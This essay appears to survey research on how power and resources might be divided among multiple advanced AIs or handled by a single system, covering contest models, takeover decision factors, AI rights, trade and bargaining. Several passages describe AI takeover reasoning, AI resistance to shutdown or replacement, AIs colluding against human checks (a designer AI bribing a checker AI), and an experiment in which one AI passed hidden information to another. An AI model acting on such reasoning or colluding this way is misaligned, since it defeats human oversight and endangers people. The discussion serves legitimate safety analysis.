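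Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate exact probabilities from bell-shaped distributions for the three times. The table gives the averages, which can be read as days, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Lag | Attack | Defense | Chance that one AI ends up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Nearly 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |

These results are extreme partly because the standard deviations are small. In the second row, the attack takes 12 days too long on average, and the combined standard deviation is only about 4 days. If it were 30 days, which seems more realistic for systems that do not exist yet, the chance would be about 34 percent. The averages matter just as much. With the original standard deviation, a lag of 21 days instead of 15 gives the leader an 8 percent chance, and a lag of 33 days gives it 92 percent.

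The two philosophers lean toward thinking the leader would win. In computer security, an attacker with few resources needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find nearly all of them. A defender with enough resources can reverse the attacker's advantage by finding and fixing most flaws.

A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. If a failed attack would do it no harm, any chance of success is reason enough to try, but retaliation or the loss of trade could make failure harmful. An AI that does not know whether it is first also has more reason to defend, since a rival may already be preparing an attack. Having many rivals also makes the leader less likely to defeat them all. A leader with a 92 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals has only a 43 percent chance of defeating all ten, if these chances are independent. They would not be independent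 if all ten ran software with the same flaw.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker, keeping AIs unsure whether they are ahead, and giving defenders automated tools that find and fix software flaws. They are less sure about encouraging more AI projects, which would shorten the lag but also make it harder for people to refrain from building power-seeking AIs or to catch the ones that get built.

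The model leaves out bargaining. A rival that makes concessions has no guarantee that the leader will not accept them and then attack anyway. AIs might solve this problem if they could verify one another's commitments, which would make a lasting division more likely than the model implies.

### What would keep a balance of power in place

A rival that survives the first attack can still fall behind later. Millidge compares the leader's head start with the time AIs need to double their capabilities by improving themselves. A leader that is 30 days ahead is about 1.3 times as capable as its rivals if a doubling takes 90 days, and about 20 times as capable if it takes a week. Millidge doubts that doublings will be that fast, because training a successor takes three to six months and each further gain requires a much larger increase in resources. But an AI that could learn new skills without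 retraining would improve faster, and Millidge is very uncertain about this.

The leader would also have to turn its capabilities into power before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack is the quickest way, since an AI that broke into a competing laboratory could delete or quietly corrupt the models there. Winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long. Weaker AIs could also unite against the leader if they saw it pulling ahead. Millidge compares this to strategy games, in which human players usually form coalitions against whoever is winning.

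According to Millidge, many competing laboratories now seem about equally advanced, which makes a decisive lead less likely. But outsiders can compare only the models they can see, and the first AI to attempt a takeover might be one its developer had kept private.

Even the expectation of a takeover could destroy the balance. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on bringing AIs into existing institutions, warns that a country has a reason to strike first if it believes, even wrongly, that a rival's AI will soon be able to conquer the world. Several of the countries that might believe this have nuclear weapons.

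A division might be very stable once the AIs have spread into space. Millidge thinks that defenders with a long head start in a distant region would be hard to dislodge. The danger would come before settlement. One AI could take most of the reachable universe without destroying the others if it could keep them from launching probes, although it might have to maintain the blockade for thousands or even millions of years.

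### Deals that leave humans out

Millidge suggests that evenly matched AIs could end a stalemate by dividing the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. Such a deal could last without giving people any share.

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) writes that the natural result of having 20 superintelligences with different goals is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity." Superintelligences could check that a promise was binding by examining one another's code. Humans cannot reason reliably about such code, so they could not verify the AIs' promises or offer equally verifiable ones in return.

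One of his examples shows why setting AIs against one another may not help. People ask one AI to design tiny machines and another to check the designs for danger, not knowing that the designer wants only staples and the checker only paperclips. The designer can bind itself to give half the universe to whichever AI approves its designs. It does not need to know what the checker wants, because half a universe is useful for almost any goal. The checker verifies the commitment and approves the designs. In a simpler version, the designer hides in its plans the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the two AIs.

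From this, Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as a single agent. If so, a world with many AIs would be safer for the AIs than a singleton, but not necessarily safer for people. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky's conclusion is a prediction about what real AIs would do and needs its own evidence. Verification may be hard even for superintelligences, and commitments could go wrong if both sides rushed to make them.

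Copies of one system seem likely to coordinate to some extent. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, observe that millions of copies with identical goals are best treated as one decision-maker if they could coordinate. In that case, the copies would bargain as one party.

AIs may also be able to communicate in ways people cannot follow. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had unfavorable inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers found no hidden meaning in this, but another AI inferred the information and based its investment recommendation on it.

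A weak party cannot easily profit from a rivalry that it does not understand. In a comment on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a reader imagines the leader of a developing country who tries to play two rival industrial nations against each other. The nations understand each other much better than the leader understands either of them, and they soon see through the scheme. Similarly, European powers often fought one another, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African government taking part.

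Foresight Institute is more hopeful. Each AI would be a small player among many with different goals, so it would have an interest in preserving rules that let it benefit from the others' work. Institutions already restrain powerful organizations by setting them against one another, as the US Constitution does with the branches of government. If the AIs joined those institutions early, they might prefer to keep them.

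That is a good reason for an AI to want rules, but the rules need not protect people. The AIs could agree to respect only the property of agents that can verify one another's code. No AI would then have to fear being next after the humans, because the rule that excluded humans would still protect every AI. Among people, by contrast, who belongs to a coalition can easily change.

Yudkowsky's argument is weakest if one of the AIs cares about people. If an aligned AI could bargain for humans and insist on their share as part of its own goals, humans would not have to read anyone's code, and the other AIs could deal with it as they deal with one another. Exclusion is therefore mainly a danger for humans without a capable and faithful representative. Those humans would need something the AIs want, or enough power to deter the AIs from taking their share.

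### What people could offer a stronger AI

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an AI that gives no weight to human welfare may leave people with something. He imagines a superintelligence that needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans who produce zinc. If people would lose less by punishing theft than from the theft itself, the AI will buy the zinc. In his other cases, the AI is too strong to punish.

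Suppose several such AIs each control a territory and people can move between them. Taking everything from the people in its territory gives an AI a payoff of S once. Many of them then leave, and it gets only s in each later period. Taking a moderate amount, which people will tolerate, gives it T in every period. Let δ be the value it places today on one unit of payoff in the next period. Moderation is better if

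T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which is the same as δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s). If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI holds back as long as δ is at least 0.5. People lose part of what they make, but the possibility of leaving protects them from losing all of it.

If there is nowhere to go, the same inequality can hold for a different reason. People who have lost everything have no incentive to produce much again, so an AI that took everything would ruin its own future income. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a population has an interest in its prosperity. Thompson thinks an AI with backup copies would probably be patient enough to tax people rather than rob them, because it could expect to exist for a very long time. It might even limit its own powers, for example by fixing the tax rate, to encourage people to produce more.

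The worst case is an AI that will have only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet, so to get a large supply it has to pay in advance. Thompson shows that it will do so if β ≥ I/E, where E is the value of the zinc it buys, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is the factor by which it discounts later gains. If E is 5 and I is 3, β has to be at least 0.6. A less patient AI ignores people, and they live at subsistence level.

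Thompson argues that people suffer the worst outcome only if they can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future. But some of the better outcomes are still very bad. He acknowledges that the argument about a ruler's interest applies equally to a slave-owner, who would provide food, health care and education only as far as these raised output. Slaves control no resources, so even healthy ones would not have the kind of share that the argument for division requires.

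### Contracts and property for AIs

Thompson's AIs can take whatever they want. Salib and Goldstein instead study AIs that have their own goals, have abilities within a wide range around human level, and would face real danger in a fight with humanity. Under current law, such an AI would be its developer's property. If it shared 40 percent of the company's goals, the company would have good reason to replace it with one that shared 80 percent. The AI would have good reason to resist, because it would fail to achieve its own goals if the company shut it down.

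In one game-theoretic model, humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both ignore the other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack although both would prefer peace.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be shut down would not fix this. People could not credibly promise to respect the right as AIs grew stronger, and every such right helps AIs only by making humans worse off. A peace treaty would also fail, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

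They propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Courts could enforce each of these small deals, and the prospect of many more would make peace valuable to both humans and AIs. Fines could also deter AIs that own property. Today the law has little to threaten a misaligned AI with, because the AI can already expect its owner to shut it down.

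Suppose that peace also brings each side an extra 300 from trade in every later period, and that each period counts 90 percent as much as the one before. The trade is then worth 2,700, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 5,700. A surprise attack is still worth 5,000, so neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. With these numbers, each side must be at least 59 percent confident that the other will keep the peace for peace to be its better choice. Salib and Goldstein point out that law can help by giving both sides a clear expectation of how the other will behave.

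Peace is stable only if the gains from trade outweigh the temptation to attack. In this example, that requires gains of at least about 222 per period.

### Once human labor has no value

Thompson's models and Salib and Goldstein's proposal both depend on people having something to sell. All three writers answer the worry that AIs will do everything better with comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain from trade by doing the work for which it gives up the least, even if its partner is better at every task.

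Suppose an hour of an AI's computing time can either produce research worth $1,000 or maintain ten server racks, while a person can maintain one rack in an hour. Maintaining one rack costs the AI $100 in lost research, so it gains by paying a person anything less than that to do it. The trade can continue as long as computing time is scarce, which may be much longer than most people expect.

But comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that people can live on. If chips become so plentiful that an hour of computing time is worth only $1, the AI can maintain a rack for ten cents, and it will never pay a person more than that for the same job. The food, land and energy that keep the person alive may also be worth more to the AI than the person's work.

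At that point Thompson's inequality works against people. It rested on the assumption that after taking everything, the AI would earn less than it would from taxes, because human output would collapse. If the AI can use the land and factories better than people do, it would later earn more. If s is 7 instead of 2, with S and T still 10 and 6, taking everything is better at every value of δ. The advantage grows with the AI's patience, so the long life that was supposed to protect people becomes a reason to replace them sooner.

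| Arrangement | What it requires | Once human labor has no value |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment for theft | People strong enough to punish the AI | Can survive while people keep that strength |
| Flight to a rival AI | Rivals that want human output and do not collude | Fails, because no rival gains by taking people in |
| A ruler's stake in human output | A patient AI that depends on this output | Fails, and patience makes it worse |
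| Trade on credit | Future output worth paying for in advance | Fails; at best the AI ignores people |
| Contracts and property for AIs | Moderately powerful AIs, working courts and continuing trade | Fails unless people have something else to sell |

An AI might not even leave people alone. Thompson assumes that it would not bother to rob people who have almost nothing, but they would still live on land it could cover with solar panels. He also suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI to pollute less, but an AI that needs nothing from people has little reason to accept a bribe.

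After their labor lost its value, people could still own valuable things such as land, chips and power plants, and some AIs might pay for art or company because it came from humans. Income from property would be enough for a good life if total wealth were vast. But the property would be safe only if somebody could defend it, since an AI strong enough to seize a power plant would not need to rent it. Salib and Goldstein accept a version of this limit by excluding high-powered AIs from their argument, because such AIs might need nothing from humans and face no danger in attacking them. They argue, however, that even a superintelligence could remain outside that category as long as human work was useful to it.

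Expecting trade to end could cause conflict before it actually ends. If people foresee that AIs will soon have no use for them and will be too strong to resist, they have a reason to attack while they still can. Salib and Goldstein call this the Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens, and they think gains from trade avoid it. That is plausible while both sides expect decades of profitable trade, but much less so if they expect only a few years of it.

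Trade may therefore be most useful for giving people time to build aligned AIs that defend them or to reach a settlement that does not depend on their labor.

### What an AI gains by taking everything

A settlement of that kind would have to give AIs less reason to take over. Carlsmith breaks an AI's decision into five factors.

- Non-takeover satisfaction is how good its best peaceful option is by its own standards.
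- Ambition is how much it values having taken over.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes the things it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- Success probability is its estimate of the chance that the takeover would work.
- Failed-takeover aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

In a simple version, let success be worth W, failure F and the best peaceful option B, and subtract i from a successful takeover for any acts the AI dislikes. With success probability p, the AI attempts a takeover if

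p × (W − i) + (1 − p) × F > B.

If W is 1 and F is 0, failure leaves the AI with nothing. An AI with no inhibitions then attempts a takeover whenever p is greater than B.

| The AI's situation | Value of peace (B) | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear values, 1 percent of resources | 0.01 | Above 1% |
| Linear values, 10 percent of resources | 0.10 | Above 10% |
| Satiable values, with a small share that gives it 95 percent of what it wants | 0.95 | Above 95% |
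| The same, but it sees only an even chance that people will keep their promise | 0.475 | Above 47.5% |
| The same as the third case, with an inhibition of 0.1 | 0.95 | No chance is high enough |

The promise of a small share deters a satiable AI far more than one whose utility is linear in resources, but only if the promise is credible, because doubt directly reduces what it is worth to the AI.

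Value fragility is usually given as a reason for people to fear an AI's ideal future, but Carlsmith thinks it also gives an AI reason to fear theirs. If people and an AI have slightly different values and both would optimize intensely, each may see the other's victory as the loss of almost everything. The best peaceful option then looks terrible to the AI, so it might gamble on a takeover that will probably fail. People could improve that option by caring somewhat about how things go by the AI's standards, or by building institutions that guarantee it a decent outcome whether or not they care.

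A guarantee of the AI's share is hard to make credible. If people can easily take the share back, the AI has little reason to trust them, but a share they cannot take back gives the AI resources it could use against them. Property rights enforced by ordinary courts may be a reasonable middle course for moderately powerful AIs.

When there are many AIs, each has less to gain from a joint takeover because they would split the winnings. Suppose 20 equally powerful AIs with linear values equally share all resources not held by humans, and each would lose its share if an attempt to take the human share failed. If people hold half of all resources, each AI has 2.5 percent and would have 5 percent after a successful takeover, so the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If people hold 1 percent, each AI already has 4.95 percent, so the chance of success would have to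 be above 99 percent. Asking for only a small share could therefore protect people better than their labor does, and that share may be enough to satisfy human values that are satiable.

This protection disappears when success is practically certain. Carlsmith points out that an AI that could take over easily and in many different ways would have a reason to do so even if peace gave it 99 percent of what it wanted, because it could gain the last 1 percent. It could also probably find a method its inhibitions allowed, unless it objected to every method of taking over. Twenty AIs facing people who cannot resist at all would also have a reason to take over, since even 1 percent of all resources is worth taking if they lose nothing by taking it.

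An aligned AI among the 20 could make the attempt risky, because the other 19 would have to defeat it as well. If they won, each would have about 5.3 percent of all resources instead of 4.95, so they would need to be more than 94 percent sure of winning for the attempt to be worthwhile. That threshold is lower than 99 percent because they would also gain the aligned AI's share, but being 94 percent sure of defeating another superintelligence is much harder than being 99 percent sure of defeating defenseless people.

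## Compromise carried out by a single system

Twenty AIs might join forces to seize even a small human share, because none of them wants what people would do with it. A singleton whose own goal was to give every value system a portion would have no reason to seize anything and no rivals to fight. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe two ways to reach a future in which many values each get at least a little. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or one extremely powerful actor could be slightly generous. The second way would give each value system a share without dividing power among several actors.

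Designs for such a singleton differ mainly in their input. This could be a list of needs that take few resources to meet, the wishes people would have after reflection, a set of weighted goals, or the system's own degrees of belief in rival moral theories.

### A small allowance for cheap values

Bostrom and colleagues begin with the wealth that superintelligence could bring. For 5 percent of world GDP to pay everyone $40,000 a year at the 2018 population, the world economy would have to grow to about $6 quadrillion, or roughly six doublings. Income per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate this growth would take about two centuries. Hanson has argued that the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives.

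In a very rich world, it matters mainly that people are at least slightly generous, while in a poor one it also matters how generous they are. If a state could give everybody on Earth an excellent life for 0.1 percent of its GDP, raising its giving from 0.1 to 10 percent would add comparatively little good. Similarly, a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals will permit factory farming while the economy is small but discourage it once the cost of doing so is trivial, whereas a planner who does not care about animals at all will never discourage it. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity," after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

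They also argue that everybody alive bears the risk of building superintelligence, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she get part of the benefit. They add that a scheme to share the gains works like insurance while nobody knows who will build superintelligence, because most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives.

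That last reason weakens as the race goes on. If ten projects are equally placed and their leaders have satiable values, the leaders should gladly sign a pact to share. Once one project is clearly ahead, its leader gains nothing by signing. Leaders with linear values have little reason to sign even at the start, unless the pact also lets them avoid what they would lose by racing.

Bostrom and colleagues also limit the allowance to goals that have some support and conflict with stronger goals only over resources. It covers a community that wants a quiet valley, but not two groups that want different temples on the same hill, however rich the world becomes.

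### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that the system take its instructions from humanity as a whole. He distinguishes what people decide from what they want, using the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not give him what he wanted.

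The AI would build a detailed model of each living person's mind and estimate what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish to be, and had grown up further with others. It would then act on the wishes that agree. Yudkowsky defines three quantities that should make it cautious. Spread is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, muddle is how far they contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

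Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so 10 percent of humanity with a strong, clear wish might outweigh 60 percent with a weak, muddled one. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should stop anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but it should not fill people's lives with them.

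This design does not guarantee anyone a share. A small sect would get its own region only if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored leaving it one, or if few people minded. Yudkowsky considered granting each person's wishes individually instead, but rejected that as a starting point because the programmers would have to fix, permanently and on the first attempt, the rules for how one person's wishes affect another's. A collective system could later choose an individual arrangement, but he thought the reverse would be impossible. He also worried that taking an infant's wishes literally might stop the infant from growing into an adult human.

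Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky changed his mind and argued that the rules about degrees of agreement should not be built in from the start, because a system that requires compromise on every change can hardly ever remove that requirement. The AI would first work out what system humanity wants, which could be a different AI, a constitution or something else. Protection for minorities is therefore one possible result. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main objections to the proposal, that it would be extremely hard to implement and that human values may not converge. If they don't, a system built as Yudkowsky describes would do very little, which is safe but leaves the resources undivided.

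### Adding goals together

A more mechanical design gives each value system a weight and maximizes the weighted sum

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …,

where each U is one system's utility function. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem supplies the argument for it. Suppose an agent acts for several parties who agree about the facts, and no other policy would make one party better off without hurting another. Then that agent's policy maximizes such a sum for some fixed set of weights. The reason is geometric. If two parties may also draw lots between policies, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a shape without dents. Any point on its outer edge touches a straight line that stays outside the rest of the shape, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

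The theorem does not determine the weights. As with the paperclip-maker that cared slightly about people, satiable human values get their full 1 percent in a weighted sum with one rival that wants as many stars as possible, unless the rival's weight is more than 100 times theirs. With two linear values, equal weights make every division equally good, and unequal weights give everything to one side. No weights can specify a two-to-one split of the stars, so the parties would have to write that split into the system separately.

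Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, examine a rule that does split them. Their subject is a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and they treat the theories as if they were parties to a negotiation. A singleton could use the same method on its own uncertainty. If pᵢ is its credence in theory i, uᵢ is how well an option does by that theory and dᵢ is the theory's disagreement point, the rule picks the option that maximizes

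(u₁ − d₁)<sup>p₁</sup> × (u₂ − d₂)<sup>p₂</sup> × …,

which is the Nash solution with the credences as exponents. If the disagreement point is zero for everyone, a linear theory in which the system has 40 percent credence gets 40 percent of the resources. A satiable theory that needs 1 percent gets it in full if the credence is at least 1 percent. With a credence of 0.1 percent, it would still be a tenth satisfied, whereas a weighted sum would leave it with nothing.

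Theories do not really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates for this outcome, including the worst available outcome for each theory and a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the result equals its credence. The choice can greatly change how much each theory gets. Suppose a satiable theory has 1 percent credence and a linear one has 99 percent. If bargaining starts from the worst outcome for each, the satiable theory gets its full 1 percent of the resources. If it starts from the lottery, the satiable theory gets about 0.02 percent and is only 2 percent satisfied, because the lottery would give it only a 1 percent chance of dictating the result.

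The result also depends on how the system groups its decisions. In one example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to the prevention of human extinction. She divides her belief equally between two theories that disagree on both choices. One puts most weight on the money and the other on the killing. If she settles the two questions separately, the compromise rule has her toss a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 by either theory. If she settles them together, she lets two die and funds the prevention of extinction, which scores 9 out of 10 by both. Likewise, a singleton that allocated galaxies one at a time would miss most of the gains from moral trade, while one that planned the whole allocation at once could carry out something like the layers of *Stratified Utopia* without any contracts.

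For linear theories, the rule is indifferent between dividing the resources and holding a lottery for all of them, with odds equal to the shares. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a drawback, since people who like to divide their donations are rarely just as happy to let a coin toss decide where the whole sum goes. In 2019 they tentatively preferred a version of the more usual approach, which maximizes expected value across theories. The published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant have since developed another bargaining approach, which gives each charity a share proportional to one's credence in the theories that recommend it. They point out that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

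### How several AIs could become one

Several AIs could create such a singleton together by bargaining over weights, jointly building a successor that maximizes the weighted sum, checking its code, and handing over their resources to it. If each of the ten rivals in the contest model expects to end up with 1 percent after their struggle, and the successor would secure each of them 10 percent, all of them should want to merge.

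Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties hold the same beliefs, and AIs with different origins might not. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the effect of differing beliefs with a robot that Alice and Bob own and that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole at 30, whatever its color. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second robot, and no robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can match it.

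In general, an efficient shared agent evaluates each option for each party using that party's own beliefs, and multiplies the party's weight by the probability the party had assigned to what the agent has since observed. Parties that predict better therefore gain power within the merged agent, as if they had all bet their shares on their predictions.

This could be disastrous for a weaker party. Suppose humans and an AI with linear values merge with equal weights, and humans again need 1 percent of all resources. Suppose also that on each of 26 occasions, the AI gave a 60 percent chance to what then happened and the humans gave it 50 percent. The AI's relative weight grows by a factor of 1.2 each time, so it ends up at about 114 times the human weight, past the point at which a weighted sum gives humans nothing. The humans would have signed willingly, since the bets were good by their own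 beliefs. A guaranteed minimum would protect them, but Critch and Russell's result implies that both sides would prefer some other contract in advance.

Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Humans who knew that a superintelligence disagreed with them would be wise to adopt its predictions before signing the contract, provided they trusted its honesty. Critch and Russell also note that a party may not want to uphold the contract after losing its bets. They wanted to make sharing an AI more attractive than racing to build one, because two nations that cannot agree on how a joint AI should behave may each rush to build their own, with less time for safety.

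Parties that don't want to merge their goals could still unite by treaty. In Bostrom's account, a multipolar world might become a singleton if a second technological leap gives one AI a decisive advantage, or if the powers agree to unify. By unifying, they would avoid the race for distant stars that Hanson describes, and arms races, which Bostrom notes are expensive even without a war. Under a treaty, the parties keep their regions and their goals, and give up only the ability to attack. The enforcer has to be stronger than any signatory, so whoever writes its instructions needs to get them right. Groups too weak to be asked to sign get whatever the signatories choose to leave them.

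### When the single system is wrong

Having a singleton carry out a compromise removes the risk that it serves only one faction, but not the risk that it ignores its instructions. Suppose developers have an even chance of making a superintelligence pursue the goal they give it, and ten human factions are equally likely to choose that goal. If the winner serves only itself, each faction has a 5 percent chance of getting everything. If the winner builds a system that shares equally, each faction has a 50 percent chance of getting a tenth. The expected share is 5 percent either way, so sharing is better for values that a small share can largely satisfy, but not for values that scale linearly with resources. Yudkowsky considered choosing a goal easier than building an AI that reliably pursues one without wiping out humanity.

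Even an obedient system may have faulty instructions, and a fault in a single system can affect every portion at once. The table is based on the assumptions that the intended portion was 10 percent and that satiable values need 1 percent.

| Error | Satiable values | Linear values |
|---|---|---|
| The portion is a tenth of what it should be | Unharmed | Lose 90 percent |
| The portion is a thousandth of what it should be | 1 percent satisfied | Lose 99.9 percent |
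| The system misreads the value slightly | Unharmed if the result is still one of the worlds they would be content with | Lose little if value is robust, nearly everything if it is fragile |
| The system leaves the value out | Lose everything | Lose everything |
| The system also serves a value that wants cruelty | May lose everything if the goods cannot offset the bads | Lose in proportion to the cruelty |

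Satiable values can therefore tolerate large mistakes in the weights. If their holders would be content with a single solar system, even a share a billion times too small would satisfy them. Misinterpretation is a much greater danger, because a larger share doesn't help if the system spends it on the wrong thing. And like any other values, satiable values get nothing if the system leaves them out.

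Who counts is partly a technical question. Yudkowsky would include the people now alive and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to add chimpanzees. Bostrom and colleagues consider digital minds, which can copy themselves. If every mind has one vote and a mind that wants paperclips makes 792 billion copies of itself, the eight billion humans are left with 1 percent of the vote. The humans could deny votes to some minds that are just like people, restrict copying, or accept that votes go to whoever can afford the copies. One version of the first option is to make votes hereditary, so that a parent shares its vote with its copies and each clan's total stays constant.

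For a value system with only one representative, an error that affects every value system is no more dangerous than one that affects it alone. If a hundred AIs each serve one value system and each has a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong, every value system faces a 5 percent risk, the same as under a single system that is 5 percent likely to get all of them wrong. Dividing the work among many AIs makes it nearly certain that most values survive somewhere, which matters to people who care about more than their own share. The division matters still more for a value system that several representatives serve independently.

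Nobody outside a singleton can correct it or make it keep the compromise. Yudkowsky suggests that a tolerant and broad-minded person, whom he calls a Last Judge, might look at the predicted outcome before the system starts and answer only yes or no. He found even this difficult, because any good future would probably contain things that horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have shocked most Americans in 1800. The judge might veto a wonderful future or approve a subtly ruined one. Yudkowsky's design also has the system replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes turn out to oppose it, but this safeguard depends on the same process that might have extrapolated those wishes wrongly.

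### Whether one ruler would reflect well

A more optimistic reply is that an allocation rule may be unnecessary, because any ruler with superintelligent advisers would eventually work out what is truly good and do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse report in their essay for Forethought that a surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this even of a global dictator.

The optimists can point out that people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, and that views on slavery and the position of women have improved over the centuries. Much moral disagreement may also rest on factual mistakes, which better advice could correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that these points support much optimism. People agree on health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may end when everyone has plenty of them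 and has to decide what to use them for. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare present opinion to two people who have walked ten meters from the same spot. The two are still close, but that is little reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles.

Past progress is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people today approve of the changes that shaped their own opinions. Groups that suffered discrimination won much of that progress by organizing and protesting, which the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot do. New kinds of digital minds might also be unable to protest if their makers design them never to complain.

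The main argument is a dilemma about whether there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, they may seem alien to a ruler, who could learn them and not care, or prefer not to learn them if believing them would force a change of behavior. If there are no such truths, nothing outside the ruler's own starting point pulls the ruler's reflection toward anyone else's conclusions. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and what physical structures produce them most efficiently.

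A ruler might also not want to reflect. Politicians generally choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone may buy a birthday present for a partner even while suspecting that a thousand years of moral thought would recommend a different use for the money.

Patience might help good values in a competitive world, since people who care about the distant future save more and may come to own more of it. A sole ruler faces no such selection pressure, which could have favored either kindness or ruthlessness.

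Bostrom and colleagues ask much less of a ruler than convergence would require. A ruler who never discovers the truth about ethics, or who wants to build statues of themselves, could still give up a ten-thousandth of the stars so that everyone else can live well. That would be enough for satiable values, but a ruler would have to converge or come very close to do as well by values that are both linear and fragile.

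### The two arrangements side by side

| | One system that compromises | Division among many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Everyone its makers decide to count, including people with no power | Holders strong enough to keep a share, and those they care about |
| Enforcement | Built into the system's goal, with nobody outside to correct it | Deterrence and verified promises, which can fail |
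| Waste | Little, mainly the cost of preventing revolt | Up to 90 percent in the contest among ten, besides any executed threats |
| Effect of a specification error | Can reach every portion | Stays in one share unless the AIs have the same flaw |

The better a division would do, the more reliable the single system has to be. With 44 independent AIs, each 10 percent likely to be aligned, satiable values had a 99 percent chance of at least one aligned holder. If the division has only an even chance of lasting with humans inside it, that falls to 49.5 percent, so a compromising system is better if it is more than 49.5 percent likely to work. For linear values, suppose that either arrangement would give humans a tenth and that the division has the same even chance of lasting. If rivalry wastes 5 percent of resources, the single system needs a 47.5 percent chance of working to do as well. If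 rivalry wastes 90 percent, it needs only a 5 percent chance.

If the AIs share flaws, a single compromising system can work even less often and still match division. A 90 percent chance of a common fate cut the value of division to 0.19 for satiable values, even with a large population of AIs. If the division also has only an even chance of lasting, its value halves again, and the single system would need to work only about one time in ten. But developers who cannot make any of their AIs share human values may be no better at making one that compromises faithfully, so the same failure could ruin the single system too.
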